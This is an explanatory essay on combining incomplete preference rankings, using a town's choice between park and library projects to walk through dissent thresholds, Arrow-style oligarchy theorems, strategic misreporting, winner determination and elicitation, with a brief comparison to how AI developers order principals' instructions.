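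Now suppose the system has forced Ana to choose and recorded P+, L, P, N as her ranking. At a threshold of one third, the method returns that ranking for the whole town. It overrules Chloe on P+ against L and Ben on L against P. Each comparison has only one dissenter, but two of the three residents have been overruled on at least one comparison. The threshold limits dissent for each pair separately, and Kadekodi and colleagues note that many more people may disagree with at least one comparison in the ranking.

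### How the method did on real rankings

Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets against four standard methods designed to rank every option. Borda's method gives each option points for its place in each ranking, and Copeland's counts each option's wins in pairwise contests. MC4 ranks options by how often a random walk guided by people's preferences visits them. Kemeny's method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. In the table, "highest" means the largest useful threshold below one half.

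| Dataset | Pairs unranked at τ = 0 | Pairs unranked at highest τ | Preferences contradicted at highest τ | Preferences contradicted by standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 basketball coaches, 100 voters | 100% | 28.6% | 6.4% | 7.9–8.3% |
| 39 seasons of the TV show *Survivor*, 6 fans | 94.9% | 42.5% | 0.2% | 6.4–6.8% |
| 20 law schools, 5 published rankings | 40.5% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 4.1–4.7% |
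| 175 computer science departments, 5 research fields | 100% | 95.5% | 0.1% | 12.2–13.7% |
| 10 kinds of sushi, 5,000 people | 100% | 0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The five law school rankings are correlated and agree on at least 59.5% of pairs, compared with the 6.25% expected from independent rankings. The departments also have five rankings, one for each research field, but at a threshold of zero all the departments fall into one tier. The fields may still agree on some pairs, because a chain of conflicts can put two options in the same tier even when every ranking places one above the other, as happened to P+ and P.

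The contradiction rates count each unranked pair as free of conflict, so a method that ranked nothing would have a rate of zero. If we divide by the share of pairs that the method did rank, its rate for the coaches rises to about 9%, slightly worse than the standard methods. For the law schools, the adjusted rate is about 3.2%, still better than the standard methods. For sushi, the method eventually ranks everything and contradicts exactly as many preferences as the others.

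The stability results have a similar limitation. The researchers dropped or flipped a tenth of the individual preferences, 100 times each, and the selective rankings never reversed a comparison. Kemeny's method reversed 29.5% of its law-school comparisons when preferences were dropped. But at the highest threshold, on every dataset except the coaches, the typical run with dropped preferences turned all of the selective ranking's comparisons into gaps. A system using that ranking would have avoided contradicting its earlier advice only because it no longer gave any.

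In another experiment, Kadekodi and colleagues took 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had labelled as toxic, benign or unsure. They used the method to combine five people's labels, trained a small language model on the result, and compared its predictions with the other 118 people's labels. The model's average error, weighting false alarms and missed cases equally, was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for a model trained on labels from a version of Borda's method. Its error rate was 40% or less for about 60% of the 118 people, compared with roughly 20% under Borda or majority vote.

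This is some evidence that combining labels differently can serve more people, although random guessing would score 50%. It doesn't test the dissent guarantee. People had labelled conversations one at a time, which produced many artificial ties, so the researchers counted only those who favoured one side of a pair and assumed that the rest deferred to them, which means the threshold no longer has its usual meaning. The same policy of letting silent people defer led to Sakamoto's cycle.

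### Is unanimity too cautious?

Suppose a fourth resident, Dan, dislikes any building work and ranks N first, followed by P+, P and L. All four residents now agree only that P+ is better than P. N becomes undominated, although the other three rank it last. Dan's ranking would have the same effect even if a thousand other residents ranked N last. Under the Pareto rule, every principal can block any comparison, and one who understands this can do so by misreporting their preferences.

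The Pareto rule treats every option alike, so it doesn't itself favour N over the projects. The status quo gains its advantage when the system also follows a second rule, to do nothing unless everyone agrees to a change. Under that rule Dan gets his first choice just by objecting, while someone who wanted the library would need everyone's consent. A dissent threshold of one quarter removes Dan's block and puts P+, P and L back in a tier above N.

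Neither the Pareto rule nor the threshold accounts for how much is at stake. Dan's ranking would be the same whether he merely disliked a week of noise or the dust would put him in hospital. The Pareto rule would let him block the park for a trivial reason, and the threshold would let his neighbours overrule him even when his health was at risk. Rankings alone can't provide the interpersonal comparison needed to tell these cases apart.

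The best defense of partial rankings is that leaving a pair visibly unranked is better than hiding the disagreement behind a verdict. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) calls consensus "only half of the story", because societies often have to confront disagreements before they can reach agreement. As Kadekodi and colleagues point out, a complete ranking doesn't show how many people it overruled, or on which pairs. Every method can produce a winner and a full order from their sushi data, but a ranking of all ten kinds has to overrule nearly half the respondents on some pairs. That may not matter to a restaurant, but a town deciding what to build might want to know before it calls the result its residents' preference.

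The reply works only if someone can act on the gap. Kadekodi and colleagues accept that an election, for instance, must produce a single winner. The town can likewise fund only one project, so it will eventually need a way to choose between P+ and L. Until then, its system can report that everyone prefers the park with the bench to the park without it, that only Dan wants no project, and that Ben and Chloe disagree about the library. It can also report that Ana can't compare the library with either park, which the council wouldn't learn from a ranking with P+ at the top.

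## Does a partial group ranking escape Arrow's theorem?

The Pareto rule leaves two options unranked whenever two principals rank them in opposite orders. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that ranks every pair of options and meets a few other modest-looking conditions must let one person dictate the result. A system that drops only the requirement to rank every pair can avoid having a dictator, but it must still give at least one of its principals a veto.

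### What Arrow proved

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose Eve takes Ana's place. She thinks a bench would bring noise at night, so she ranks P first, then L, then P+, then N. Ben and Chloe outvote her on the bench and put P+ above P. Ben and Eve put P above L, while Chloe and Eve put L above P+, so every project loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785. Of the 216 ways in which three people can rank three options without ties, only 12 produce a cycle, but a rule that must work for any set of rankings has to deal with those 12 too.

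Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is itself a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y.
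- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Four options allow 75 complete rankings, counting ties, so the first condition requires a rule for three residents to give consistent answers for 421,875 combinations. Many voting rules avoid the theorem by giving up independence, so people's views about the bench can affect the choice between the plain park and the library.

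Arrow later justified requiring a ranking on the grounds that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path it takes. With Eve in town, the council's choice would. If the council first compares P+ with P and then compares the winner with L, it chooses the library. If it first compares P with L and then compares the winner with P+, it chooses P+. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Charles Plott with showing that transitive strict preferences are enough for path independence, so Arrow's full condition isn't needed. Gaps in the ranking don't make the result depend on the path if the council keeps every undominated option at each stage. Any option it drops is then beaten by one that it keeps, so the order of comparisons can't change the final list.

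### Who holds a veto?

Once rankings can have gaps, "dictator" can mean several things. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, define three kinds:

| Kind of dictator | What the group's ranking does |
|---|---|
| Strong dictator | Copies this person's ranking exactly, including its ties and gaps |
| Dictator | Puts x above y whenever this person prefers x to y |
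| Weak dictator | Puts x above y or leaves the pair unranked whenever this person prefers x to y |

The Pareto rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and its result is always transitive, yet it has no dictator. Ben prefers P+ to L, but either Chloe's disagreement or Ana's inability to compare them is enough to leave the pair unranked. Ben can't impose his preference, but nobody can reverse it, so he is a weak dictator, as are Chloe and Ana. The term "weak dictator" sounds worse than it is, because it covers both a town where everyone has a veto and a town that applies the Pareto rule to Ben and Chloe and ignores everyone else.

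Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed that every rule of this type gives one or more people a veto. He assumed that individuals have complete rankings, kept Arrow's domain, unanimity and independence conditions, and let the group's ranking have gaps as long as it was transitive. Each such rule has exactly one oligarchy, which is a set of people with two powers. If all its members prefer x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y. If even one member does, the group's ranking can't put y above x or level with it. The group's ranking therefore leaves a pair unranked whenever two members have opposite preferences over it. If the oligarchy has only one member, that person is Arrow's dictator.

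The proof takes the smallest set of residents who can settle every pair by agreeing. Suppose Chloe belongs to it and prefers L to P+, but the town's ranking puts P+ at least as high as L. By independence, the town's ranking of L and P+ can't depend on where people place P. So suppose Chloe and every member who shares her preference rank P between the two, the other members rank P below both, and everyone outside the set ranks P first. All the members now prefer L to P, so the town does too, and by transitivity it also prefers P+ to P. But only the other members rank P+ above P. They have settled that pair against everyone else, and an earlier step in the proof shows that people who can do this for one pair can settle every pair. They would then form a smaller set that can settle every pair, which is impossible because the original set was the smallest.

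If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the oligarchy has to be the whole town. Weymark proved that, with a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the Pareto rule is the only one left. Eisermann extended this result to people like Ana, whose own rankings have gaps. The only other rule his conditions allow is useless because it ranks all options as tied whatever anyone thinks. So a system that treats its principals equally, compares options one pair at a time and keeps its rankings consistent has to use one of these two rules.

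The alternative is to share authority less widely. Three people usually agree on more pairs than ten do, so an oligarchy of three in a group of ten would tend to rank more pairs than the Pareto rule. But the other seven would have no say unless a member of the oligarchy was indifferent. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading authority and making the ranking as complete as possible.

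Eisermann proves that people like Ana don't make new rules possible, because every rule for complete rankings that satisfies unanimity and independence extends to partial rankings in exactly one way. A member of the oligarchy who can't compare two options then blocks the comparison, just as a member who disagrees would. Rules can differ only in how they treat ties. In one of Eisermann's examples, a decision requires two voters to agree. If the second is indifferent, the first decides alone, but if the first is indifferent, the second needs a third voter's consent.

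Keeping the group's ranking complete doesn't remove the vetoes. Allan Gibbard had already shown in 1969 that a rule that must rank every pair, but whose ties needn't be transitive, also produces an oligarchy. Disagreements between its members become ties. If Ben and Chloe were the members, L would tie with both P+ and P, even though P+ beats P. The town would be making the same mistake as a system that records Ana's gaps as indifference. Weymark notes that when nobody is indifferent, both kinds of oligarchy leave the same options undominated. A council that only wants the shortlist could therefore use either, but a later calculation that treats the recorded ties as equal value will give wrong results.

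The same pattern appears beyond preferences. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) study rules for combining any set of networks over the same points, including rankings and groupings of similar items. They identify conditions that only oligarchic rules can meet, and slightly stronger ones that only dictatorial rules can meet.

### Can the town insist on a winner?

If the group ranking leaves two options unranked, the town still has to choose what to build. It might accept unranked pairs lower down but require the top options, those that no other option beats, to be tied, so that it could pick any of them. Pini and colleagues consider a slightly looser requirement: in every group ranking, either all the top options are tied or all the bottom ones are. They prove that, with at least two principals and three options, any rule that meets this requirement along with unanimity and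 independence must have a weak dictator.

They spell out the proof for tied bottom options. Suppose every resident puts L strictly first or strictly last. The town must then put L at one end too. If it put L between the parks, say below P+ and above P, everyone could start to prefer P to P+ without moving L past anything. Unanimity would then require the town to put P above P+, but independence would keep P+ above L and L above P, so P+ would also be above P.

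Now suppose everyone starts with L last, and the residents move it to first place one at a time. The town's ranking starts with L at the bottom and finishes with L at the top, so one resident's move, say Chloe's, must lift it off the bottom. Next, suppose Chloe ranks P+ first, then L, then P, while the others keep L where it was when she moved it and rank the two parks however they like. The town must put P+ above L, because everyone ranks that pair as they did just before Chloe's move, when L was at the bottom. It can't put P above L, because everyone ranks that pair as they did just after her move, when L was at the top. If P were level with P+ or above it, P would be above L. So nobody can reverse Chloe's preference for P+ over P.

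Without the requirement, the ranking could have gaps at the bottom. L could then be at the bottom without being below P+, and the argument would fail. Pini and colleagues repeat the steps with other options, and use the requirement again to show that the same person has a veto over every pair.

Weymark's theorem guarantees vetoes even without any such requirement. Combining the two results shows that if all the principals have complete rankings, one of them must be a full dictator. If the oligarchy had two members, their rankings could be exact opposites, which would leave every pair unranked, including those at the top and bottom. The requirement forbids this, so the oligarchy can have only one member.

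If the principals' own rankings can have gaps, no rule meets the requirement. Suppose everyone in a town is like Ana and can't compare L with either park, and the rule ties L with P. If everyone prefers P+ to P, the rule must rank L below P+. If everyone prefers P to P+, it must rank L above P+. But nobody can compare L with P+ in either case, so independence requires the rule to rank them the same way both times. A similar contradiction follows if the rule ranks one of the incomparable options above the other. When nobody can compare any of the options, the group's ranking must therefore have a gap between every pair, including at the top and bottom.

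### When majority voting works

These results assume that people might have any preferences. Pini and colleagues also look for situations in which majority voting is safe. Their majority rule, defined for rankings without ties, puts x above y only if the people who prefer x outnumber those who prefer y and those who can't compare the two combined. For Ben, Chloe and Ana, it settles the same four pairs as the Pareto rule. But if two neighbours who share Ben's ranking moved in, three of the five residents would prefer both parks to the library. Majority rule would then rank P+ first, followed by P, L and N, whereas the Pareto rule would still leave the library unranked against the parks.

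With partial rankings, the majority can violate transitivity either by producing a cycle or by putting x above y and y above z but leaving x and z unranked. Pini and colleagues prove that neither problem occurs if the rankings meet a condition adapted from Amartya Sen's work on complete rankings. The condition is that, however the gaps in people's rankings are filled without adding ties, every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last.

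The original town meets this condition. However we fill in Ana's gaps, nobody ranks P first among the three projects, because all three residents prefer P+ to P. In any trio that includes N, nobody ranks N first. The condition fails when Eve replaces Ana, because each project then comes first for one resident, second for another and third for the other, which is how the cycle arose.

Another of their results covers people who rank very little. It applies if, among any three options, each person either ranks at most one pair or puts one option above two that they can't compare. It also applies if "above" is changed to "below" for everyone. In both cases, majority voting never produces a chain of three options, so it can't violate transitivity. The result doesn't help the town, because all its residents rank P+ above P and P above N.

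The system can check either condition once it has collected everyone's rankings. If either holds, majority rule may give the system more verdicts than unanimity would, without giving any individual a veto in a group of this size. But the system can't guarantee in advance that majority rule will work, because one newcomer with unusual views about benches can stop it from working.

### Lying about what you can compare

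The example so far assumes that the residents report their preferences honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that honesty is hard to guarantee. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from complete rankings without ties, and at least three options can win. If nobody can ever do better by misreporting their ranking, the rule always picks one particular person's favourite.

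Pini and colleagues extend this theorem to partial rankings and to rules that can return several winners. They first define what it means to gain from a lie when the winners form a set. A voter gains if the lie removes a winner that they like less than one that remains. A voter also gains if the lie adds an option that they prefer to any of the original winners, or one that isn't worse than at least one of them. If no voter can ever gain by lying and each option can be the sole winner, there is at least one weak dictator. For rules that choose winners, this means a person who always has at least one of their top options among the winners.

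The Pareto rule doesn't stop people from gaining by lying. When everyone is honest, it leaves P+ and L on the town's list. If Ben pretends that he can't compare P+ with P, the town can no longer put P+ above P, so P joins the list. By Pini and colleagues' definition, the lie benefits him because he prefers P to L, which was already listed. If the council then drew lots, his lie would raise the chance of getting some kind of park from one half to two thirds. He'd be better off as long as he valued P closer to P+ than to L. To have a reason to lie, he'd only need to suspect that L would make the list.

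Ben could get the same result by claiming to prefer P to P+, but he'd risk exposure if he later had to choose between the two. If he claims he can't compare them, he can choose either without contradicting himself, so forced choices can't reveal the lie, just as they couldn't reveal Ana's honest gaps. The system could repeat the small-improvement test, but Ben can lie about the improved option too.

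Eisermann points out that under the Pareto rule a single voter can block a comparison by claiming to be unable to make it. Ignoring such claims would silence Ana along with Ben, and Sakamoto showed that treating them as abstentions can produce cycles. Restricting the vetoes to a few people doesn't solve the problem either because, as Eisermann notes, people whose answers can never affect the result have no reason to reveal their preferences truthfully.

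### Putting one principal first

The town could stop trying to treat everyone equally and use a priority rule, which puts the residents in a fixed order and lets each one settle only what those before them left open. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002), in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, generalise this "lexicographic" rule and report that it is the only way to combine preferences that meets a set of natural conditions similar to Arrow's. For complete rankings, Eisermann proves that every rule satisfying unanimity and independence is a priority rule. If every resident must have some influence, a town of three has only six priority rules to choose from, one for each order of the residents.

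The answer depends on what it means to leave a pair open. In the version that Pini and colleagues describe, the next principal can settle ties in the first principal's ranking but not gaps. If Ana comes first, the town's ranking is the same as hers, including the gaps between L and the parks. The Pareto rule gives the same ranking, and the system wouldn't need to ask Ben or Chloe anything. If Ben comes first, the town gets his complete ranking, and Chloe's love of the library has no effect.

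Passing Ana's gaps down as well can create a cycle, depending on who comes next. If Ben is next, his preferences fill the gaps and the result is his own ranking, which keeps all of Ana's comparisons. Passing them to Chloe also works. Eve, however, ranks P above L and L above P+, which creates a cycle with Ana's preference for P+ over P, even though neither woman's own preferences are circular. This happens because Eve disagrees with Ana about the bench, and her other two comparisons together imply the preference for P over P+ that Ana has already overruled.

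A system that only has to choose one option can avoid cycles. It can drop every option that Ana ranks below another, which leaves P+ and L, and let Eve pick between them. She picks L. But if P+ had never been available, Ana would have ruled out only N, and Eve would have picked P. Adding a park with a bench therefore switches the system's choice from the plain park to the library, even though the town doesn't build the park with the bench.

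In *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, Maynard-Reid and Lehmann study how an agent should combine reports from sources of differing reliability, and explain when less reliable sources can safely fill the gaps left by more reliable ones. In their example, a space robot hears about a fault from a technician, a manager and a programmer, and consults a less reliable source only when the more reliable ones have no opinion. If no two sources are equally reliable and each source's ranking is modular, the combined ranking is always transitive. A ranking is modular if, whenever x is above y, any third option is below x or above y. Modularity makes "no opinion" behave like a tie. Ana's ranking isn't modular, because she puts P+ above P but puts L neither below P+ nor above P.

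Their approach also makes more sense for beliefs than for preferences. If the technician doesn't know whether a system is overloaded, the manager's guess may be better than nothing, and Maynard-Reid and Lehmann treat such opinions as defaults until better information arrives. The same reasoning applies when the system has barely questioned a principal. But Ana's gap isn't due to missing information, and a junior principal's preference doesn't show what Ana would have said.

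When sources have equal rank, Maynard-Reid and Lehmann accept all their opinions and mark contradictions as conflicts, which they keep separate from ties. In their example, a group choosing a film may as well follow a passer-by's suggestion if everyone is indifferent, but the suggestion shouldn't settle the matter if the group is already divided. Their method also adds whatever follows from the combined opinions. Ben ranks P above L and Chloe ranks L above P+, so the method infers a reason to put P above P+. All three projects end up in conflict, even though Ben and Chloe both want the bench.

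Maynard-Reid and Lehmann say that their method circumvents Arrow's theorem "in a satisfactory manner". It changes Arrow's conditions to do so. Their version of the Pareto principle only requires the result to include a reason to favour what everyone favours, and it also allows a reason against it. Their version of independence makes an exception when other options create a conflict. These changes may be acceptable for a robot that needs to detect conflicts between its sources, but they're less attractive for a town, because they turn an undisputed preference for a bench into a dispute.

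### How AI developers order their principals

AI developers already use something like a priority rule. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, sorted instructions into five levels, and an instruction gave way to a conflicting one from a higher level. From highest to lowest, the levels were root rules from OpenAI, system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and guidelines that users could override. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, who build products on Claude, and then to users, but this order is only rough. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't direct it to work against users' basic interests.

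Both orders settle many conflicts between levels, and both generally let lower levels decide what higher ones don't mention. This is sensible when silence means an operator doesn't mind, but it carries the same risk as passing Ana's gaps to Eve. Suppose the council is the operator, Eve is the user, and the council instructs the system to prefer parks with benches. If the system follows the council on the bench and Eve on everything else, it gets the same cycle. If the council has thought about the library and can't compare it with a park, it has to say so, because the system can't otherwise tell a considered gap from an oversight.

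Ranking people by level of authority doesn't settle a conflict between two people on the same level. In the Model Spec, a later instruction replaced an earlier one from the same level. That works well for one user who has changed their mind, but if Ben and Chloe shared a conversation, whoever wrote last would get their project. Anthropic's constitution lets operators say how much authority each user has and put different users in charge of different areas. If the council doesn't say, the order of authority gives the system no reason to favour Ben over Chloe.

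Dividing authority by area has its own problem, which Sen identified in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a conflict between respecting unanimous preferences and giving each person a domain in which their own preferences prevail. Suppose the council puts Dan in charge of parks and Ben in charge of the library. Dan ranks N first, followed by P+, P and L, so he uses his authority to put N above P+. Ben uses his to put L above N. Both prefer P+ to L, so the three rankings form a cycle. To break it, the system has to overrule one of them in his own area or reject their shared preference for P+ over L.

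## Which option wins when some rankings are incomplete?

Instead of putting one resident first, the town could hold a vote. But most voting rules need a full ranking from everyone. To use one, the system must either fill the gaps in Ana's ranking or change the rule to count partial rankings.

### Filling the gaps in every possible way

In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang (2005) apply the voting rule to every way of completing the voters' rankings. An option is a possible winner if it wins or ties for first in at least one completion, and a necessary winner if it does so in all of them. There is always a possible winner, but there may be no necessary one.

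They consider only completions without ties, which leaves three of Ana's five. The table shows the results under plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, and under Borda's method, which here gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place.

| Ana's completed ranking | First places, P+ to L | Borda: P+ | Borda: L | Borda: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P+, P, L, N | 2 to 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
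| P+, L, P, N | 2 to 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| L, P+, P, N | 1 to 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Under plurality, P+ and L are both possible winners, but neither is a necessary winner. P+ wins in two of the three completions, but this doesn't give it a two-thirds chance of winning unless the completions are equally likely. Under Borda, P+ wins or ties in every completion, so it is a necessary winner.

Konczak and Lang think their method is better suited to voters whose full rankings the system doesn't yet know than to voters who refuse to compare some options. If the system had barely questioned Ana, L would be a possible winner because she might put it first. If she really can't compare the library with the parks, a necessary winner is still informative, because it would win however the gaps in her ranking were filled. But that guarantee holds only for the voting rule in use.

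### Where Borda's verdict comes from

Ben prefers P+ to L, Chloe prefers L to P+, and Ana can't compare them. P+ still gets a higher Borda score than L because of where Ben and Chloe rank the plain park, P. Ben ranks P between P+ and L, so his ballot puts P+ two points ahead of L. Chloe ranks P below both, so hers puts L only one point ahead.

If the council removes P from the list, first place is worth 2 points and second place 1. Ben's and Chloe's ballots now cancel out, and the winner is whichever option Ana's completion puts first. Borda no longer has a necessary winner, even though P could not have won and all three residents prefer P+ to it.

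The council could also get the opposite result by replacing P with L−, a plan for shorter library hours that everyone ranks below L and above N. Suppose Ben ranks the options P+, L, L−, N, and Chloe ranks them L, L−, P+, N. If Ana can't compare P+ with either library plan, L scores 7, 8 and 8 in the three possible completions of her ranking, while P+ scores 7, 6 and 5. L is now the necessary winner, though nobody has changed their mind about P+ and L. Whoever drafts the list can therefore decide the result by adding an inferior version of their favourite project.

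Ben's ranking of P above L might be evidence that he would mind losing the park more than Chloe would mind losing the library, as a defender of Borda could argue. But if Ben hardly cares about the bench, which is the only difference between P and P+, the extra point reflects almost nothing. Borda violates Arrow's independence condition, so it can count places in a ranking as evidence, but it counts them the same way whether or not they reflect strong feelings.

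### How hard the winners are to compute

With three completions, the system can try them all. But a resident who hasn't ranked any of ten options has 3,628,800 possible rankings, so longer lists need a shortcut. Konczak and Lang proposed comparing each option's best possible score with the worst possible scores of the others. Ana's ranking alone shows why this fails for possible winners under Borda. P scores at most 2, when L is below it, and P+ scores at least 2, when L is first. Because these scores come from different completions, P passes the test for a possible winner even though P+ beats it in every completion.

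*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) corrected the mistake and showed how hard both questions are for common rules. The table lists its results and some earlier ones. "Fast" means an algorithm can answer the question in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means the problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete, so nobody knows a fast algorithm and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

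| Rule | How it picks a winner | Could this option win? | Must this option win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Fast | Fast |
| Veto | Fewest last places | Fast | Fast |
| Borda | Most points for position | Hard | Fast |
| Maximin | Most support in its worst head-to-head contest | Hard | Fast |
| Bucklin | Reaches a majority of ballots soonest, counting down from first place | Hard | Fast |
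| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | Hard | Hard |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the strongest down, skipping any that create a cycle | Hard | Hard |
| Voting tree | Knockout tournament of majority votes | Hard | Hard |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places | Hard | Hard |

According to *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020), finding possible winners is hard for every rule in the standard family of rules that give points for position, except plurality and veto. Xia and Conitzer proved that it stays hard for Borda even if each voter leaves at most four pairs of options unranked. Ana leaves two pairs unranked.

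These results describe the worst case as the list of options grows. If the number of options is fixed and every vote counts equally, both questions can be answered quickly for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. The town therefore won't run into this difficulty, but a system choosing among thousands of possible budgets might.

### Choosing the next question

Konczak and Lang also show that the system can stop asking questions once every possible winner is also a necessary winner, because further answers can't change the result. The town's Borda vote hasn't reached that point, because L could still tie with P+. A council that is happy with any joint winner could stop anyway and build P+.

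When no option is sure to win, Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, choose the one that could turn out least badly. If s(x, v) is the score of option x in completion v, the maximum regret of choosing x is

MR(x) = max over v of [ max over y of s(y, v) − s(x, v) ].

The maximum regret of option x is the largest number of points by which x could fall short of the best option. The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is zero, the option wins or ties in every completion of the rankings.

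The recommended option may be unable to win. Lu and Boutilier give an example that works with 41 voters who each approve two options. Option B will get exactly 20 approvals. A and C are sure of 10 each, and each of the other 21 voters will approve at least one of them. Either A or C must get at least 21 approvals, so B can't win. B is still recommended because it can fall short of the winner by at most 11 approvals, whereas A or C could fall short by 21. Lu and Boutilier don't consider this a flaw, because choosing a possible winner can be much riskier.

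*Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (2020) uses the worst case for the current recommendation to decide which voters to ask and what to ask them. It reports that this approach found good and often optimal winners after voters had revealed a relatively small part of their rankings.

A simplified version picks the question whose least helpful answer leaves the least regret. In the town example, suppose the system has Chloe's full ranking but only part of Ben's and Ana's. Both prefer P+ to P and rank N last, but the system doesn't have their rankings of the library (L). Under Borda, P+ and L could each lose to the other by up to 3 points.

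The system could ask Ben to choose between P+ and L, which would leave a regret of at most 1, or between P and L, which might leave a regret of 2. It asks about P+ and L, and he chooses P+, which can now lose by at most 1 point. The best next question is to ask Ana to choose between P+ and L, because either answer would reduce the regret to zero.

It is also a question she can't answer. If the system makes her choose and she says "library", it will recommend L, which is then sure to win or tie. If it had asked Ben to choose between P and L instead, he would have said "park", and P+ would have been sure to win or tie whatever Ana thought. Both recommendations have zero regret, so the town's project depends on whom the system happened to ask. Lu and Boutilier say they don't consider voters who can't compare some options. A system that uses their method needs to let people decline a question,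 and to ask someone else when they do.

### Counting a partial ranking as it stands

Other rules use only the comparisons people submit, without filling the gaps. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019) let people submit whichever comparisons they can make, as long as these don't form a cycle. To choose a single winner, their rules give each comparison a weight based only on how many comparisons that person submitted, then pick the option whose winning comparisons have the highest total weight. If everyone ranks every option, all of these rules choose the same winner as Borda.

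Ben and Chloe each submit six comparisons, and Ana submits four. With constant weights, every comparison counts as 1. With what Terzopoulou and Endriss call equal-and-even weights, each person has a total weight of 1, divided equally among their comparisons, so each of Ben's and Chloe's comparisons counts as one sixth and each of Ana's as one quarter.

In *Voting with Partial Orders*, Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) extend plurality and veto, which they call anti-plurality, to partial rankings. Rules in their plurality class give points only to a person's top options, those the person ranks below no other option. Ana has two, P+ and L. The uniform plurality rule gives each top option one point, while another rule in the class gives it one point for every option the person ranks below it. The uniform anti-plurality rule takes a point from each of a person's bottom options, those the person ranks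 above no other option. For each of the three residents, the only bottom option is N.

| Rule | P+ | L | P | Winner | Winner without P on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 7 | 5 | 4 | P+ | P+ and L tie |
| Equal-and-even weights | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.75 | P+ | P+ and L tie |
| Uniform plurality | 2 | 2 | 0 | P+ and L tie | P+ and L tie |
| Top options, one point per option beaten | 5 | 4 | 0 | P+ | P+ and L tie |
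| Uniform anti-plurality | 0 | 0 | 0 | P+, L and P tie | P+ and L tie |

Three of the rules choose P+ only because P is on the list. Ana's preference for the bench gives P+ an extra point against the library, although she has said she can't compare the two.

Uniform plurality avoids this. An option that everyone ranks below some other option is never a top option, and removing it doesn't create new ones, so it can't affect the result. Ben also gains nothing from his earlier lie. If he pretends that he can't compare P+ with P, the plain park gets one point, and P+ and L still tie with two. However, the rule ignores everything below the top of each ranking. In the town, it returns the same two options as the Pareto rule, and the council still has to choose between them.

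### What the rules' conditions demand

Terzopoulou and Endriss use two conditions to compare the weights. One is restricted majoritarianism, which applies to two options that nobody compares with anything else. If more people prefer one of them, the group must rank it higher. Only constant weights guarantee this. Suppose one resident says only that a plain park is better than one with a bench, while two others prefer the bench and each make two more comparisons between unrelated projects. With equal-and-even weights, the plain park gets one point and the park with a bench gets two thirds of a point, so the plain park ranks higher even though two of the three residents prefer the bench.

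The splitting condition concerns deals made before a vote. Suppose one resident cares only about the bench and another only about the library's opening hours, and they agree that each will submit both comparisons. Each preference then counts twice under constant weights, but only once under equal-and-even weights, because two people each give it half a point. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that only equal-and-even weights prevent such deals from changing the result when each person starts with a single comparison, or when everyone in the deal starts with the same number. No weights prevent this for every deal, and no weights satisfy both splitting and restricted majoritarianism.

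Equal-and-even weights also give people a reason to hide comparisons. If Ana stopped reporting that she ranks P above N, her other three comparisons would each count for one third instead of one quarter. This weighting may be fair to someone who has only one strong opinion, but the system can't distinguish that person from someone who has strategically left out their other comparisons.

Endriss and Fioravanti prove that uniform plurality is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. If two separate groups of voters share some winners, the combined group must choose exactly those. If only one person votes, every winner must be one of that person's top options. Finally, under strong contraction, when a voter removes options from their top set, every other winning option must still win.

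Strong contraction is the most debatable of these, because it forces the rule to ignore how people rank the options below the top. It also prevents the rule from giving more weight to someone with a single favourite than to someone with several top options. Rules that give more points to a sole favourite become possible if a weaker condition replaces strong contraction and an added condition stops a few voters from overruling a sufficiently large majority. The uniform anti-plurality rule has a similar characterisation based on people's bottom options.

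### Letting a model of each person fill the gaps

A person who faces hundreds of options will leave most of them unranked, which gives the rules above few rankings to count. *PreFAIR* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2024) describes hiring committees whose members rank only their top choices from a large applicant pool. If a fair shortlist needs four applicants from some group and the members have ranked only three from that group between them, no way of combining their rankings can produce it, so the system needs other information about the applicants.

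Some earlier systems used such information to predict the missing preferences. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. About 1.3 million people had made about 18 million choices between two outcomes, or about 14 each. The researchers used each person's answers to fit a model that scored any outcome by features such as the number and age of the people at risk. They then averaged the models' weights into a single model that could decide new dilemmas.

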